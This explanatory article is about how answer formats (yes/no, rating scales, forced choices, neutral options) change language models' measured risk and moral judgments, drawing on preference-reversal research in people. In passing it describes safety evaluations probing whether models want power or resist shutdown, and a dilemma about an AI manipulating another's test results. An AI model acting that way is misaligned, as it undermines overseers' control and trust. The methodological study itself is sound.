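# How the required answer format affects language models' risk judgments and choices

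## What is an answer format, and why might it change the answer?

An answer format is the form a language model's answer must take, such as a number, a word, a yes or no, a choice from a list of options, or free text. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text in reply to text, so in principle they can answer any question at any length. But researchers who test models for safety often tell the model to reply with one digit or one letter, because they want thousands of answers that a script can score. The researchers then use the scores to make claims about the model, for example that it underrates some risk or would rather not be shut down.

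Such claims assume that the researcher would have got the same judgment by asking for it in another form. Psychologists and economists have studied how often that assumption fails in people for more than fifty years. They always test a whole instrument, which combines the answer format with the wording and the rule that turns answers into scores.

### One question in seven formats

Suppose an AI agent, a language model that can act on a computer as well as write, has the job of freeing up space on a company's server. It is about to run a command that deletes a folder. The folder looks like old logs, but it might hold the only copy of a backup. This table gives invented answers to the question of whether the agent should run the command.

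| Answer format | What the researcher asks | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Number | What is the chance, in percent, that this command destroys data someone needs? | 30% |
| Verbal probability | Which word fits that chance: unlikely, possible or likely? | "Unlikely" |
| Rating scale | How risky is the command, from 0 to 10? | 6 |
| Yes or no | Should the agent run the command? | "No" |
| Pick from options | (A) Run the command, or (B) ask the folder's owner first? | B |
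| Free text | What should the agent do next? | A paragraph that recommends listing the files and looking for a second backup |
| Token probabilities | Should the agent run the command? (The researcher reads the model's internal figures.) | 0.8 on "No", 0.2 on "Yes" |

A verbal probability is a word or phrase that states a likelihood, and in tests it usually comes from a closed list. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), for example, instructs the model to choose only one term from those supplied. A model that would have written "a small but real chance" has to pick the closest term on the list instead. On a rating scale, "risky" covers both how likely the damage is and how bad it would be, so a 6 out of 10 can't be read as a 60% chance of damage.

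Before a language model outputs a piece of text (a token), it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The model never states these probabilities, but a researcher with access to them can see how likely "Yes" and "No" each are. A probability of 0.8 for "No" means that the model would begin its answer with "No" about eight times in ten if sampled many times at standard settings, not that the command has an 80% chance of doing damage.

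### What else changes along with the format

Suppose a model looks more cautious when a researcher replaces the percentage question with the yes-or-no question. The new format could be the cause, but so could the new wording, or any change in the answer labels, their order, or whether the model may reason before it replies.

*Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) shows how to separate the effect of the reply labels from that of the rest of the prompt. Small open models judge whether a proposed answer to a question is correct, and they reply with Yes/No, True/False, A/B, B/A, 1/0, Correct/Incorrect, or one of two full sentences. All seven conditions share the same ten instruction wordings, and only the clause that explains what each reply means differs. If the verdicts change between "True/False" and "1/0", a researcher can therefore attribute the change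 to the labels, which wouldn't be possible if the whole prompt had been rewritten for each format.

A prompt's layout and wording can vary while the required answer stays the same. In the choice game of *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), the model always picks one of two options, which appear as plain lines, a bulleted list, a table, a JSON object (a common data format for programs) or a block of code. The wording ranges from terse to the style of a game-show host. Separately, the design adds or drops whole sentences, including an instruction to pick exactly one option and another to weigh the options before answering. These two instructions should each be varied on their own, because the first makes the task a forced choice (a pick with no neutral answer) and the second invites the model to reason.

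Permission to reason is the hardest of these features to isolate. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models to turn eleven probability words into numbers from 0 to 100, first as a bare integer and then with a short explanation. With the explanation, each model's repeated answers usually clustered more tightly, but the models differed more from one another. Reasoning may not explain these changes, because the second prompt also asked for a JSON object and listed the number before the explanation. A model that followed that order would have given its number before writing any of the explanation. Every prompt also defined both ends of the scale, because in early trials models sometimes read it backwards and gave high numbers to unlikely events. Such a mistake would otherwise have looked like an unusual judgment of risk.

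### When different answers agree

In the example of the agent and its folder, the model's answers were "30%", "unlikely" and "no". Refusing to go ahead can seem inconsistent at first with judging damage unlikely.

It depends on what is at stake. Let *p* be the probability that the command destroys something important, *B* the benefit if all goes well, and *L* the loss if it doesn't. On average, running the command yields (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*, and leaving the folder alone yields nothing. Running it therefore pays only when (1 − *p*)*B* is larger than *pL*, which rearranges to

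*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

If the loss is nine times the benefit, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. At a 30% risk the average result is 0.7*B* − 2.7*B*, a loss of twice the benefit. So a model can hold that damage is less likely than not, call it "unlikely", and rightly refuse. (The formula assumes that damage wipes out the benefit. If the disk space is gained either way, the threshold becomes *B*/*L*, about 11%, and little changes.)

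The same calculation can also be used to infer the stakes from the answers. Someone who sees only "30%" and "no" can infer that the model treats the loss as more than 7/3 of the benefit, which is a plausible view of a lost backup. Almost any single percentage is consistent with almost any single decision if the stakes can vary, so the researcher has to fix the stakes to detect a contradiction. If the loss is fixed at nine times the benefit, "5%" and "no" conflict, because at 5% the expected benefit of running the command is greater than the expected loss.

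Some pairs of answers conflict whatever the values of *B* and *L*. For example, a model contradicts itself if it says "no" to running the command but then picks "run it" over "leave the folder alone". In the table, however, the alternative to "run it" is "ask the folder's owner first", which isn't an option in the yes-or-no question. A model that prefers asking to running the command, and running it to doing nothing, could consistently say "yes" in the first format and choose to ask in the second.

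### Preference reversals in people

Economic theories of choice usually assume procedure invariance, which means that a person's ranking of two options should not depend on how they are asked. Someone who prefers one gamble to another should choose it when offered both, and should also put a higher price on it.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, built pairs of gambles to break that rule. One pair went like this:

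- The safer bet: a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1. Its expected value, the average result over many plays, is $3.95.
- The long shot: a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2. Its expected value is $3.94.

In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. That price is a certainty equivalent, the sure amount a person values as much as the gamble. Of the 173 students, 127 (73%) reversed their preference in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet, later putting a higher price on the long shot. The opposite reversal was rare, and 83% of the students never made it.

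The money in that experiment was imaginary. In a smaller one, 14 students played for real winnings after long instructions, and 11 of them still reversed their preferences at least some of the time. In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student chose the safer bet all three times and priced it at 400 points each time, but he priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. A trader who owned both bets could sell him the long shot for 550, swap it for the safer bet he says he prefers, and buy that back for 400. The trader would then own both bets again and have gained 150 points. The experimenters explained a scheme of this kind to participants who wouldn't otherwise change their answers. Two of the eleven they interviewed still kept their answers.

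That student's figures also show the difference between reliability and validity, which people tend to confuse. A measurement is reliable to the degree that it gives the same result when repeated, and valid to the degree that it captures what its user wants to know. His choices were perfectly reliable, and his prices put the long shot first every time. But the two methods disagreed, so they can't both have been valid measures of which bet he preferred.

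Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether carelessness could explain the result. They assumed that everyone answers from one true preference but makes mistakes at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. No combination of true preference and error rates could produce the pattern they saw. Even the closest fit would require the two kinds of reversal to be equally common, but in the first experiment they made up 42.5% and 3.1% of responses.

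Economists were reluctant to believe these findings. Grether and Plott designed the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics, but the paper made the effect famous among economists.

Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that a person who has to name a price for a bet starts from the amount to win, which is already in dollars, and adjusts downwards, usually too little. Choosing between bets offers no such starting point. In 1988 Tversky, Sattath and Slovic turned this kind of idea into a general theory in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*. Under contingent weighting, the weight people give each attribute of an option depends on the kind of response they have to make. They give more weight to the attribute that matters most to them when they choose than when they match, which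 means producing a number that makes two options equally attractive. Ratings seem to fall in between, according to *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*.

A small change in how much weight people give the odds can reverse their ranking of two bets. *Preference reversal in quantum decision theory* (Yukalov and Sornette, 2015) describes a study that compared an 8/9 chance of winning 4 with a 1/9 chance of winning 40. In that study, 71% of people chose the safer bet, but 67% put a higher price on the riskier one. Suppose a person scores each bet by raising the chance of winning to some power *a* and multiplying by the prize. With *a* = 1, the score is the expected value, and the riskier bet scores higher, 4.44 to 3.56. The safer bet is eight times as likely to pay, but the riskier one pays ten times as much, so the ranking reverses once 8 to the power *a* exceeds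 10. This happens at about *a* = 1.11, which means giving the odds 11% more weight when choosing.

Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) also found that ratings and prices put gambles in different orders, but the pattern did not fit the theory of contingent weighting.

### Three explanations for a real shift

Researchers now run similar comparisons on language models, using gambles and prices as well as moral and safety questions. Whether models are more sensitive to the format than people is a separate question. For both people and models, researchers first need to rule out noise. A respondent with one stable view can still give different proportions of answers in two formats if one format is noisier. For example, a model that leans towards refusing might say "no" 95% of the time in one format and 60% of the time in a noisier one.

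In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) collected 323 earlier experiments on people and allowed for both noise and differences between individuals, which Lichtenstein and Slovic's check had left out. Even under their strictest assumptions about both, only 20% of the experiments differed significantly from what stable preferences could produce. They then used data in which the same people had both chosen and named values. With some further statistical assumptions, they rejected stable preferences in roughly 80% of 84 groups of data, but choosing made people look more cautious in only about half of the groups. Comparing two averages therefore seems to be a weak test. Putting both formats to the same respondent is much better, and this is easy with a model.

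If a shift remains after that, the model may be answering a different question in each format. In the example of the 30% risk and the refusal, the first answer describes the world and the second recommends an action. Neither is wrong, but they should not be treated as two measurements of the same quantity. A researcher can check for this by stating the stakes in the prompt. If the decisions then match the threshold formula, the two answers did not really conflict.

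Alternatively, the model may have a stable judgment, and the format adds a bias to it. For example, a model might lean towards "yes" regardless of what "yes" stands for. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) measures this tendency by comparing yes-or-no answers with free sentences about the same moral stories. If the researcher swaps the meanings of the labels, a model with this bias should still favour the same label. If the bias is consistent enough, the researcher can subtract it.

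In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024) defend an account of this type for people. They argue that a long shot is hard to compare with sure money, and that this difficulty pulls people's valuations towards the middle of the range of prices on offer, which inflates the long shot's value. In their experiment with 151 people, the usual reversal appeared when participants valued gambles in money. When participants instead stated what chance of winning $24 would be as good as each gamble, they valued the safer gambles more highly on average, in line with the choices. Participants also reported being less sure of their valuations where, according to their account, the comparison is hard.

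The remaining explanation is that there is no settled judgment to find. Many psychologists explain preference reversals this way. They think people construct a preference when asked for one, and construct a different one when asked differently. Shubatt and Yang's result doesn't rule this out. If people give more weight to whatever shares its units with the answer, then answering in probabilities should favour the safer gamble too, whether or not they have a stable preference. In a language model, the sign would be an answer that keeps changing when wording, order and labels change in ways that shouldn't matter, with no pattern that a correction could remove. A researcher who finds this can still report how the model answers each version of the question, but has no grounds for calling any one of those answers the model's view.

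## What does a forced choice change, compared with a scale or a middle option?

A rating scale lets a model show how strongly it leans, and a middle option lets it avoid taking a side. With a yes-or-no question, weak and strong support both become "yes", and a model with no view still has to pick a side. This mostly adds noise if the weak and undecided answers split evenly, but if nearly all of them fall on one side, the forced answers suggest an opinion that a scale wouldn't show.

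### From a scale to yes or no

In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025) directly compared binary answers with ratings of support from 0 to 10. They gave five models from 2024, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3, 210 statements about values, such as "Abortion should be a legal option". Each prompt described a survey respondent (age, sex, education, political views and so on) and told the model to answer as that person would. Most models answered as about 30 different respondents per statement.

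To compare the formats, Lu and colleagues turned each rating into a vote. Anything above the middle of the scale counted as support and anything below it as opposition, while a rating of exactly 5 went to one side at random. A second experiment did the same with 213 news headlines, which the models judged positive or negative. There the scale ran from 1 to 6, so it had no middle point. These are the averages over the five models:

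| Task | Answer format | Supportive or positive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Value statements | Scale from 0 to 10, split at the middle | 74.5% |
| Value statements | "Yes" means support | 60.7% |
| Value statements | 1 means support, 0 means oppose | 65.7% |
| Value statements | 0 means support, 1 means oppose | 58.7% |
| Headlines | Scale from 1 to 6, split at the middle | 39.9% |
| Headlines | The letters K and L, with their meanings swapped half the time | 24.6% |
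| Headlines | "Is this headline positive?" ("Yes" means positive) | 23.2% |
| Headlines | "Is this headline negative?" ("No" means positive) | 59.3% |

Support for the value statements fell by about 14 points when yes or no replaced the scale. The two versions with 1 and 0 swap the labels, so averaging them cancels any liking for one label. That average is 62.2%, still 12 points below the scale. (Llama 3.3 was an exception, because its lean towards opposition disappeared when 0 stood for support.)

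Positive judgments of the headlines fell similarly, but when "No" was the positive answer, they rose to 59.3%, far above the figure from the scale. Lu and colleagues conclude that the models lean towards negative judgments in binary formats and also favour the word "No".

Another possible explanation for the headline results is that the models may have had no way to answer "neither". Only 23.2% of answers to "Is this headline positive?" were "Yes", and only 40.7% of answers to "Is this headline negative?" were "Yes", so the models must have answered "No" to both questions in at least 36% of cases. For a bland headline, that is the sensible answer to both. The prompts did say that "No" meant "negative" in the first version and "positive" in the second, but a model that took the questions literally would produce this pattern without any bias toward the word "No". This doesn't explain everything,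 because the K and L version contained no "Yes" or "No" and still produced few positive judgments.

### How much the cutoff decides

The 14-point fall depends on treating 5 as the point where a respondent switches from "no" to "yes". But someone who rates a proposal 6 out of 10 may still vote against it if "yes" means more to them than a slight lean. If the models say "yes" only for ratings of 7 and above, support drops even though no judgment has changed. The experiment on values therefore shows that the models' switching point is above the middle of the scale, which is a bias only if the switching point should be at the middle.

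The random treatment of ties probably matters less. Half of all 5s counted as support, so turning all of them into a "no" would lower support by half their share. This could explain a drop of 13.8 points only if nearly 28% of all ratings were exactly 5. A fall also appeared with the headline scale, which had no middle point.

The models' answers on the headlines can also be compared with human judgments, because eight people had rated each headline. Compared with these human ratings, the models' ratings showed no systematic bias, but their binary answers leaned negative. However, the human raters used only a seven-point scale, so nobody knows at what rating they would have switched from one binary answer to the other.

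Noise seems a contrived explanation for both shifts. It pulls any share towards 50%, so a noisier binary format could explain the fall from 74.5% on the scale to 60.7%. But the share of positive headlines moved away from 50%, from 39.9% on the scale to 24.6% in the binary format, so for headlines the scale would have to be the noisier format.

The role-play is harder to discount. Every answer reflects both the model's response to the format and its portrayal of, say, a retired conservative filling in a survey, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts might give other results. The models are unlikely to be faithfully imitating people, however, because people tend to say "yes" more often in binary formats. Lu and colleagues cite a survey of Honduran households in which people were 13% more likely to do so. All five models also date from 2024, and the experiment doesn't show how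 large the effect would be in current ones.

### Later tests of the lean towards "no"

The closest follow-up is Braun's *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025). Acquiescence bias is people's tendency to agree with whatever a survey puts to them. Braun asked five models questions about legal texts, wording the questions in several forms. The neutral form named two options, for example whether a contract clause was "Valid" or "Void". Another form was "Is this clause valid?", and a third was "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?". The study used no role-play or rating scale.

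In English, all five models chose the first option, that the clause is valid, less often when the question became yes or no. GPT-4o chose it 2,129 times out of 3,394 in the neutral form, but answered "Yes" to it only 1,249 times. Braun concludes that models favour the word "no" whether it signals agreement or disagreement. The "disagree" question doesn't really support this. There "No" means that the clause is valid, so a consistent GPT-4o would have answered "No" 2,129 times. It did so 1,476 times, and the other four models also chose "valid" less often than in the neutral form. The models seem to have moved away from that option in both yes-or-no forms, whether that required "No" or "Yes". Since it always came first in the neutral question, a preference for whatever is listed first could have inflated the baseline. In German and Polish, Braun found no clear pattern.

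Factual questions make a cleaner test because they have right answers. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, put the same questions to four models as yes or no and as a choice between two written-out answers. For each format, they measured how much more accurate a model was on questions whose right answer was negative than on questions whose right answer was positive. A model that says "no" too readily has a large gap. The gap was consistently larger with yes or no, so the excess seems to come from the format and not from a pessimistic view of the facts. The gap was largest when the model lacked the relevant knowledge. Adding an "I don't know" option generally reduced it, but asking for step-by-step reasoning tended to increase it.

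This fits the idea that "no" is the default for undecided cases. It is harder to reconcile with Lu and colleagues' K and L result, where neutral labels didn't remove the lean. One difference is that Song and colleagues wrote out both answers in full, while K and L were codes for "positive" and "negative".

Models also differ in which way they lean. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found some strongly biased towards "yes" and others towards "no". *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates the effects of the word, the printed order and the verdict itself, and found a different mix in each model. For survey questions about values, *GYROval* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons of forced choices with freer formats and describes the direction of the effect as disputed. In one comparison, cultural leanings grew stronger when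 the closed options were removed, while in another, answers stayed fairly consistent. A general correction, such as adding 14 points to every "yes", would therefore be a mistake.

### Grading the options by danger

Some researchers were dissatisfied with yes-or-no safety tests before these experiments. In 2023 and 2024, many researchers relied on a large set of yes-or-no questions published by the AI company Anthropic, on topics such as whether a model wants power or minds being shut down. Shi and Xiong (2024), in *CRiskEval*, translated many of these into Chinese, added new ones, and replaced "yes" and "no" with four written answers that ranged from safe through neutral and moderately hazardous to extremely hazardous. They put the resulting 14,888 questions to 17 models.

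One model, Qwen1.5-14B, also answered 953 questions about survival in both formats. With yes or no, it gave the risky answer 39% of the time. With four options, it picked one of the two hazardous answers 28% of the time. Of its 374 risky yes-or-no answers, 164 became safe or neutral when it had four options, while 37 of its 547 safe answers became hazardous.

In other cases, the four options made models look worse. On one question about power, 11 of the 17 models chose the extremely hazardous answer. In the yes-or-no version, four had given the risky answer, seven had given the safe one, and six had abstained. The four options also spelled out motives and reasons that a bare "yes" leaves open, so more than the number of options changed.

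CRiskEval gives each model a risk score from 0 to 100, with its four kinds of answer worth 0, 25, 75 and 100 points. A model that always chose the neutral answer would score 25. GPT-4-turbo, the best of the 17 models, scored 24. The score alone therefore can't distinguish a model that always chooses the neutral answer from one that usually picks the safe answer and sometimes a hazardous one.

### When every model picks the middle

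Adding a neutral option can make an apparent preference disappear. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o values lives differently by country, based on forced choices such as saving people in the United States or in Nigeria. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell asked GPT-4o to compare saving one person from each of two countries. They tested every pair of 11 countries in both orders, with three repeats. On a four-point scale with no middle option, the model's answers produced a ranking of countries. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose "No preference" every time.

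Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that the ranking was largely a product of the question. The result clearly limits what one can claim from the forced version. But a model could give these answers either because it is indifferent and breaks ties by some trivial habit, or because it has a preference but has learned that "No preference" is the proper answer to questions about human lives. These two kinds of model behave alike when there is one life on each side. Unequal numbers could distinguish them, because a model that is only breaking ties should switch as soon as the other side offers one more life. Mazeika and colleagues calculated exchange rates to measure this kind of trade-off, but Khan and colleagues note that they didn't repeat that part of the method. They also tested only GPT-4o.

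Tests of social bias give some reason to think that a forced choice can reveal a preference that separate questions miss. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) asked models about people one at a time ("Should the school hire Mary?") and in direct comparison ("Mary or James?"), without enough information to determine the answer. In one set of scenarios, where someone stood to receive an advantage, Llama 3.1 70B showed no gap between women and men when asked about them separately. When it had to choose, it favoured the woman in nearly nine cases out of ten. A model can recommend hiring either candidate and still favour one, and a forced choice turns even a slight preference into a lopsided count. When the prompt contained enough information to determine the answer, the two formats no longer differed significantly.

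Marcuzzi and colleagues then offered a neutral option. The models picked a person less often, but those picks were still heavily skewed. A high share of neutral answers is therefore weak evidence that a model has no preference. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o chose only the neutral option, so there were no other picks to check for skew.

The position of a neutral option can affect how often a model chooses it. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) varied the position of the "unknown" option in a social-bias test. The model chose it 92.6% of the time when it came first and about 95% of the time otherwise. For 7.8% of the questions, changing only the position changed whether the model answered or abstained, although the overall rate was nearly the same whichever fixed order the test used.

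Removing the middle option can make it easier to rank models. Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, ran a pilot study of altruism with three options: favour yourself, favour others, or balance the two. Every model chose "Balanced" every time, so the results could not be used to compare them. In the redesigned test, 24 models faced 17 forced choices, such as whether a friend with $100 should keep it all or donate it all. The models chose the altruistic option between 48% and 85% of the time.

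It's less clear what these percentages measure. Someone who would give away $20 of the $100 has no way to say so. In another scenario, the choice is between keeping $10 and splitting it $5 each, and the even split counts as the altruistic answer. A model that always favors balanced answers would score as altruistic on that question but would have to guess on the $100 one.

Andric also reports that models overestimate their altruism, because they rated themselves at 77.5% on average but acted altruistically only 65.6% of the time. The 77.5% is an average rating of 5.65 on a scale from 1 to 7, converted to a percentage. There is no reason to expect a model that rates itself 5.65 out of 7 to choose the altruistic option in 77.5% of these particular dilemmas. If the scenarios asked for smaller sacrifices, the gap might shrink or reverse. Lu and colleagues' cutoff has the same problem, because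 a position on a scale doesn't translate naturally into a share of yes-or-no decisions.

### Neutral answers and the gap between stated and chosen values

The effect of the middle option is especially large in research that compares the values a model professes with the choices it makes. Much of this work uses AIRiskDilemmas, a set of 3,000 dilemmas that Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*. Like CRiskEval, it is based on simple yes-or-no questions about AI risk. Chiu and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to turn each of 1,040 such questions into ten detailed situations, then sampled the 3,000 dilemmas from these. In one, an AI system finds that another AI has been manipulating its test results, but exposing it would halt promising trials for terminally ill patients. The model must choose between two actions.

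Each action is labeled with the values that support it, from a list of 16 that includes truthfulness, privacy and care. If the model reports the manipulation, that counts as a win for truthfulness over protection. The researchers then rank the 16 values using Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players from their wins and losses. To get the stated order, they ask the model which of two values matters more, for every pair and in five wordings.

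Chiu and colleagues compared how each model ranked 16 values when asked with how it ranked them when choosing. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. The correlation was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models put privacy 14th when asked and first when choosing. With only 16 values, a correlation between about −0.5 and 0.5 isn't statistically distinguishable from zero, so these figures show a lack of agreement and not a reversal.

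Both orders came from forced choices. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, repeated the comparison with 24 models and then added two neutral answers, "equal" and "it depends". When asked directly about pairs of values, the models gave a neutral answer between 48% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. The match between stated and chosen values changed with the options on offer:

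| Direct questions about values | Dilemmas | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varies widely between models, about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Markedly higher, about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The rise in the middle row may come from removing arbitrary answers. Suppose a model firmly ranks privacy above creativity but has no view on privacy against justice. If it must choose between privacy and justice, its answer may depend on something trivial, such as which value comes first in the sentence. Many such answers make the stated order less reliable. When the model can say "it depends", those comparisons drop out, because Mahajan and colleagues rank the values by their share of wins among decided comparisons only. The dilemmas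 still force a choice, so all 3,000 contribute to the order derived from them.

If the dilemmas also allow neutral answers, there may be few choices from which to rank a model's values. Mahajan and colleagues excluded models that were neutral more than 99% of the time. A model that was neutral 98% of the time would stay in, but its Elo ratings for 16 values would rest on only the 60 dilemmas where it chose a side, so chance would determine much of the order. The low correlation in the bottom row therefore mostly shows that models often decline to rank their values, and it is poor evidence that they act against the values they state.

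Dropping neutral answers can also distort the ranking. Each value appears in 150 direct questions (15 rivals, two orders and five wordings). In a hypothetical case, privacy wins three of these, loses none and gets 147 neutral answers, while truthfulness wins 100, loses 20 and gets 30 neutral answers. If the neutral answers are dropped, privacy ranks higher because it wins 100% of its remaining comparisons and truthfulness wins 83%. If each neutral answer counted as half a win, truthfulness would lead by 77% to 51%. Mahajan and colleagues left the neutral answers out because keeping them would create widespread ties, but they also write that researchers should model neutrality explicitly and not discard it.

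Deleting neutral answers from the data is also different from removing the neutral option from the question. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) illustrates the effect of removing an option with a survey question on how important family is. With all options present, a model might put 84% of its probability on "very important" and 7% on "not very important". If "not at all important" were removed, the figures might become 75% and 15%, even though that option had almost no probability. The odds between these two answers would fall from 12:1 to 5:1. Deleting the option's answers from the data and rescaling the rest would have kept the odds at 12:1.

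The answer options also affected whether more capable models had better-matched values. Among 16 models with a published capability score, capability and match were correlated (0.58) in the set-up of the middle row but essentially unrelated in the other two. Wording may have contributed to this difference and to the rise from 0.2 to 0.7, because the questions with neutral answers describe the two values as in conflict and the original questions of Chiu and colleagues do not.

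"It depends" is arguably the right answer to an abstract question such as whether privacy or care should come first, because the priority does depend on the case. A dilemma gives the model a specific case. An AI agent that has found manipulated test results, for example, can't act on "it depends". It has to report them, keep quiet or hand the decision to someone else.

### Refusing when the price is known

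Whether it is right to hand over a decision or refuse to answer depends on how bad a mistake would be. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave six models multiple-choice questions, stated the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal, and told the models to score as high as possible. A refusal always scored 0.

The threshold rule from the agent and folder example applies here too. With 1 point to gain and 8 to lose, the model should answer only if it is more than 89% sure. With 8 to gain and 1 to lose, 11% is enough, so even a blind guess among four options is worth making.

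The models followed this logic poorly. In the most extreme setting, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so answering could never score higher than refusing. Yet on a set of graduate-level science questions, the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. Well-founded certainty would make answering harmless, but it can't account for such low refusal rates, because GPT-4o got only about half of these questions right. In the settings where guessing would raise the expected score, the models made the opposite mistake and refused some questions.

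Wu and colleagues also posed the bet without a question, as a blind pick among four boxes with the same points. In the extreme setting, the models refused this bet 93% to 99% of the time. So the models could weigh gains against losses, but they mostly failed to do so when they also had to work out an answer and judge how sure they were of it.

Models scored better when the task was split into separate prompts, in which they first answered, then estimated their confidence, and finally decided whether to submit the answer or refuse. When a correct answer gained 1 point and a wrong one lost 8, this raised GPT-4o's average on the science questions from −3.21 to −0.05 points per question. The averages of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to reason at length before answering, rose from −1.74 to −0.52 and from −1.41 to −0.23 respectively. All three still answered too often, since refusing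 every question would have scored 0. A refusal rate from a single prompt is therefore a poor measure of how a model weighs the penalty for error, because the models were far more cautious on the same questions, with the same points, when the decision to refuse had its own prompt.

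## Why do models answer a moral question and its opposite inconsistently?

When there are only two options, reversing a yes-or-no question should reverse the answer. Someone who says "no" when asked whether they would leave an important call to help a roommate should say "yes" when asked whether they would stay on the call. Language models often say "no" to both questions. That can be correct when asked whether a headline is positive or negative, since it may be neutral, but a person on a call must either stay or leave.

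### The same dilemma asked both ways

The best-known evidence comes from *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), which compared people with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the studies. In the first, 285 people from a representative US sample and the four models answered 13 moral dilemmas, such as one about medically assisted suicide, and 9 problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. The second, with 474 new participants, reworded the dilemmas into logically equivalent versions. The third used everyday conflicts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour.

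The models showed two biases that are easy to confuse. Omission bias is a preference for leaving things as they are. A model with this bias says "no" to leaving the call and "yes" to staying on it, which is consistent and perhaps morally defensible. A model with a yes-no bias says "no" to both questions, so its advice depends on how the user phrased the question.

People have omission bias too, but the models had more of it. When the altruistic option meant carrying on as before, the four models chose it 99.25% of the time on average, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. When it required action, they chose it about half the time. People chose it about half the time in both cases. The yes-no bias seems more specific to models. On the Reddit stories, it averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points in the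 four models.

The Reddit questions are not perfect opposites, though. They asked whether the narrator was wrong to do something, and whether the narrator would be wrong not to do it. Someone who thinks both choices are acceptable can answer "no" to both without contradiction. People were less likely than the models to do so on the same questions, so the wording alone doesn't explain the difference. But the models may have been more willing to find both choices acceptable.

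Even where the questions are true opposites, a model could lean towards "no" for several reasons. If the prompt ends with "answer yes or no", the model could be drawn to the word "no" itself, to the last option listed, or to the answer that rejects the proposal. Labels were already a known problem in moral tests. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that renaming "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change models' judgments.

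### Separating the view from the bias

Huang (2026) tried to separate these causes in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*. The study uses 20 dilemmas, 19 of them taken word for word from Cheung and colleagues. The paper's revised version covers ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 23 configurations, which differ in the model and in how much it may reason before answering. The models received about 1.35 million prompts in total, each in a fresh conversation.

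The basic unit is a flip pair, two versions of a question that pose the same decision but swap one feature. Here the swapped feature is usually a single word:

- Do you *approve* of the act?
- Do you *oppose* the act?

Let *p*(+) be the share of answers that endorse the act when the question says "approve", which means the share of "yes". Let *p*(−) be the share that endorse it when the question says "oppose", which means the share of "no". The model's stance *z* and its bias *b* are then

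*z* = *p*(+) + *p*(−) − 1

*b* = *p*(+) − *p*(−).

Stance and bias both run from −1 to 1. Suppose a model says "yes" to "approve" 90% of the time and "no" to "oppose" 30% of the time. Its stance is 0.9 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.2, slightly in favour of the act, and its bias is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The positive bias means the model says "yes" too often, as it also says "yes" to "oppose" 70% of the time. A researcher who asked only about approval would report strong support.

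The bias also determines the share of "yes" answers. In a balanced set, which pairs each question with its opposite, a consistent model says "yes" to one question in each pair, or exactly half of all questions. A model with bias *b* says "yes" to a share of (1 + *b*)/2, so a bias of 0.6 corresponds to 80% "yes" answers.

A model that says "no" to everything has *p*(+) = 0 and *p*(−) = 1. Its bias is correctly measured as −1, but its stance is measured as 0, the same as for a model that is truly torn. The binary answers alone can't show whether such a model has a view, so Huang needed a measurement that uses neither "yes" nor "no".

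### What the ratings show

The models also rated each act. Huang varied the scale (0 to 10 or 0 to 100), the wording (whether the act is acceptable, right, or something one should do), which end of the scale meant approval, and whether the model rated the act or its alternative. The average across the resulting 24 versions of the question is a second measure of stance, *θ*, which also ranges from −1 to 1.

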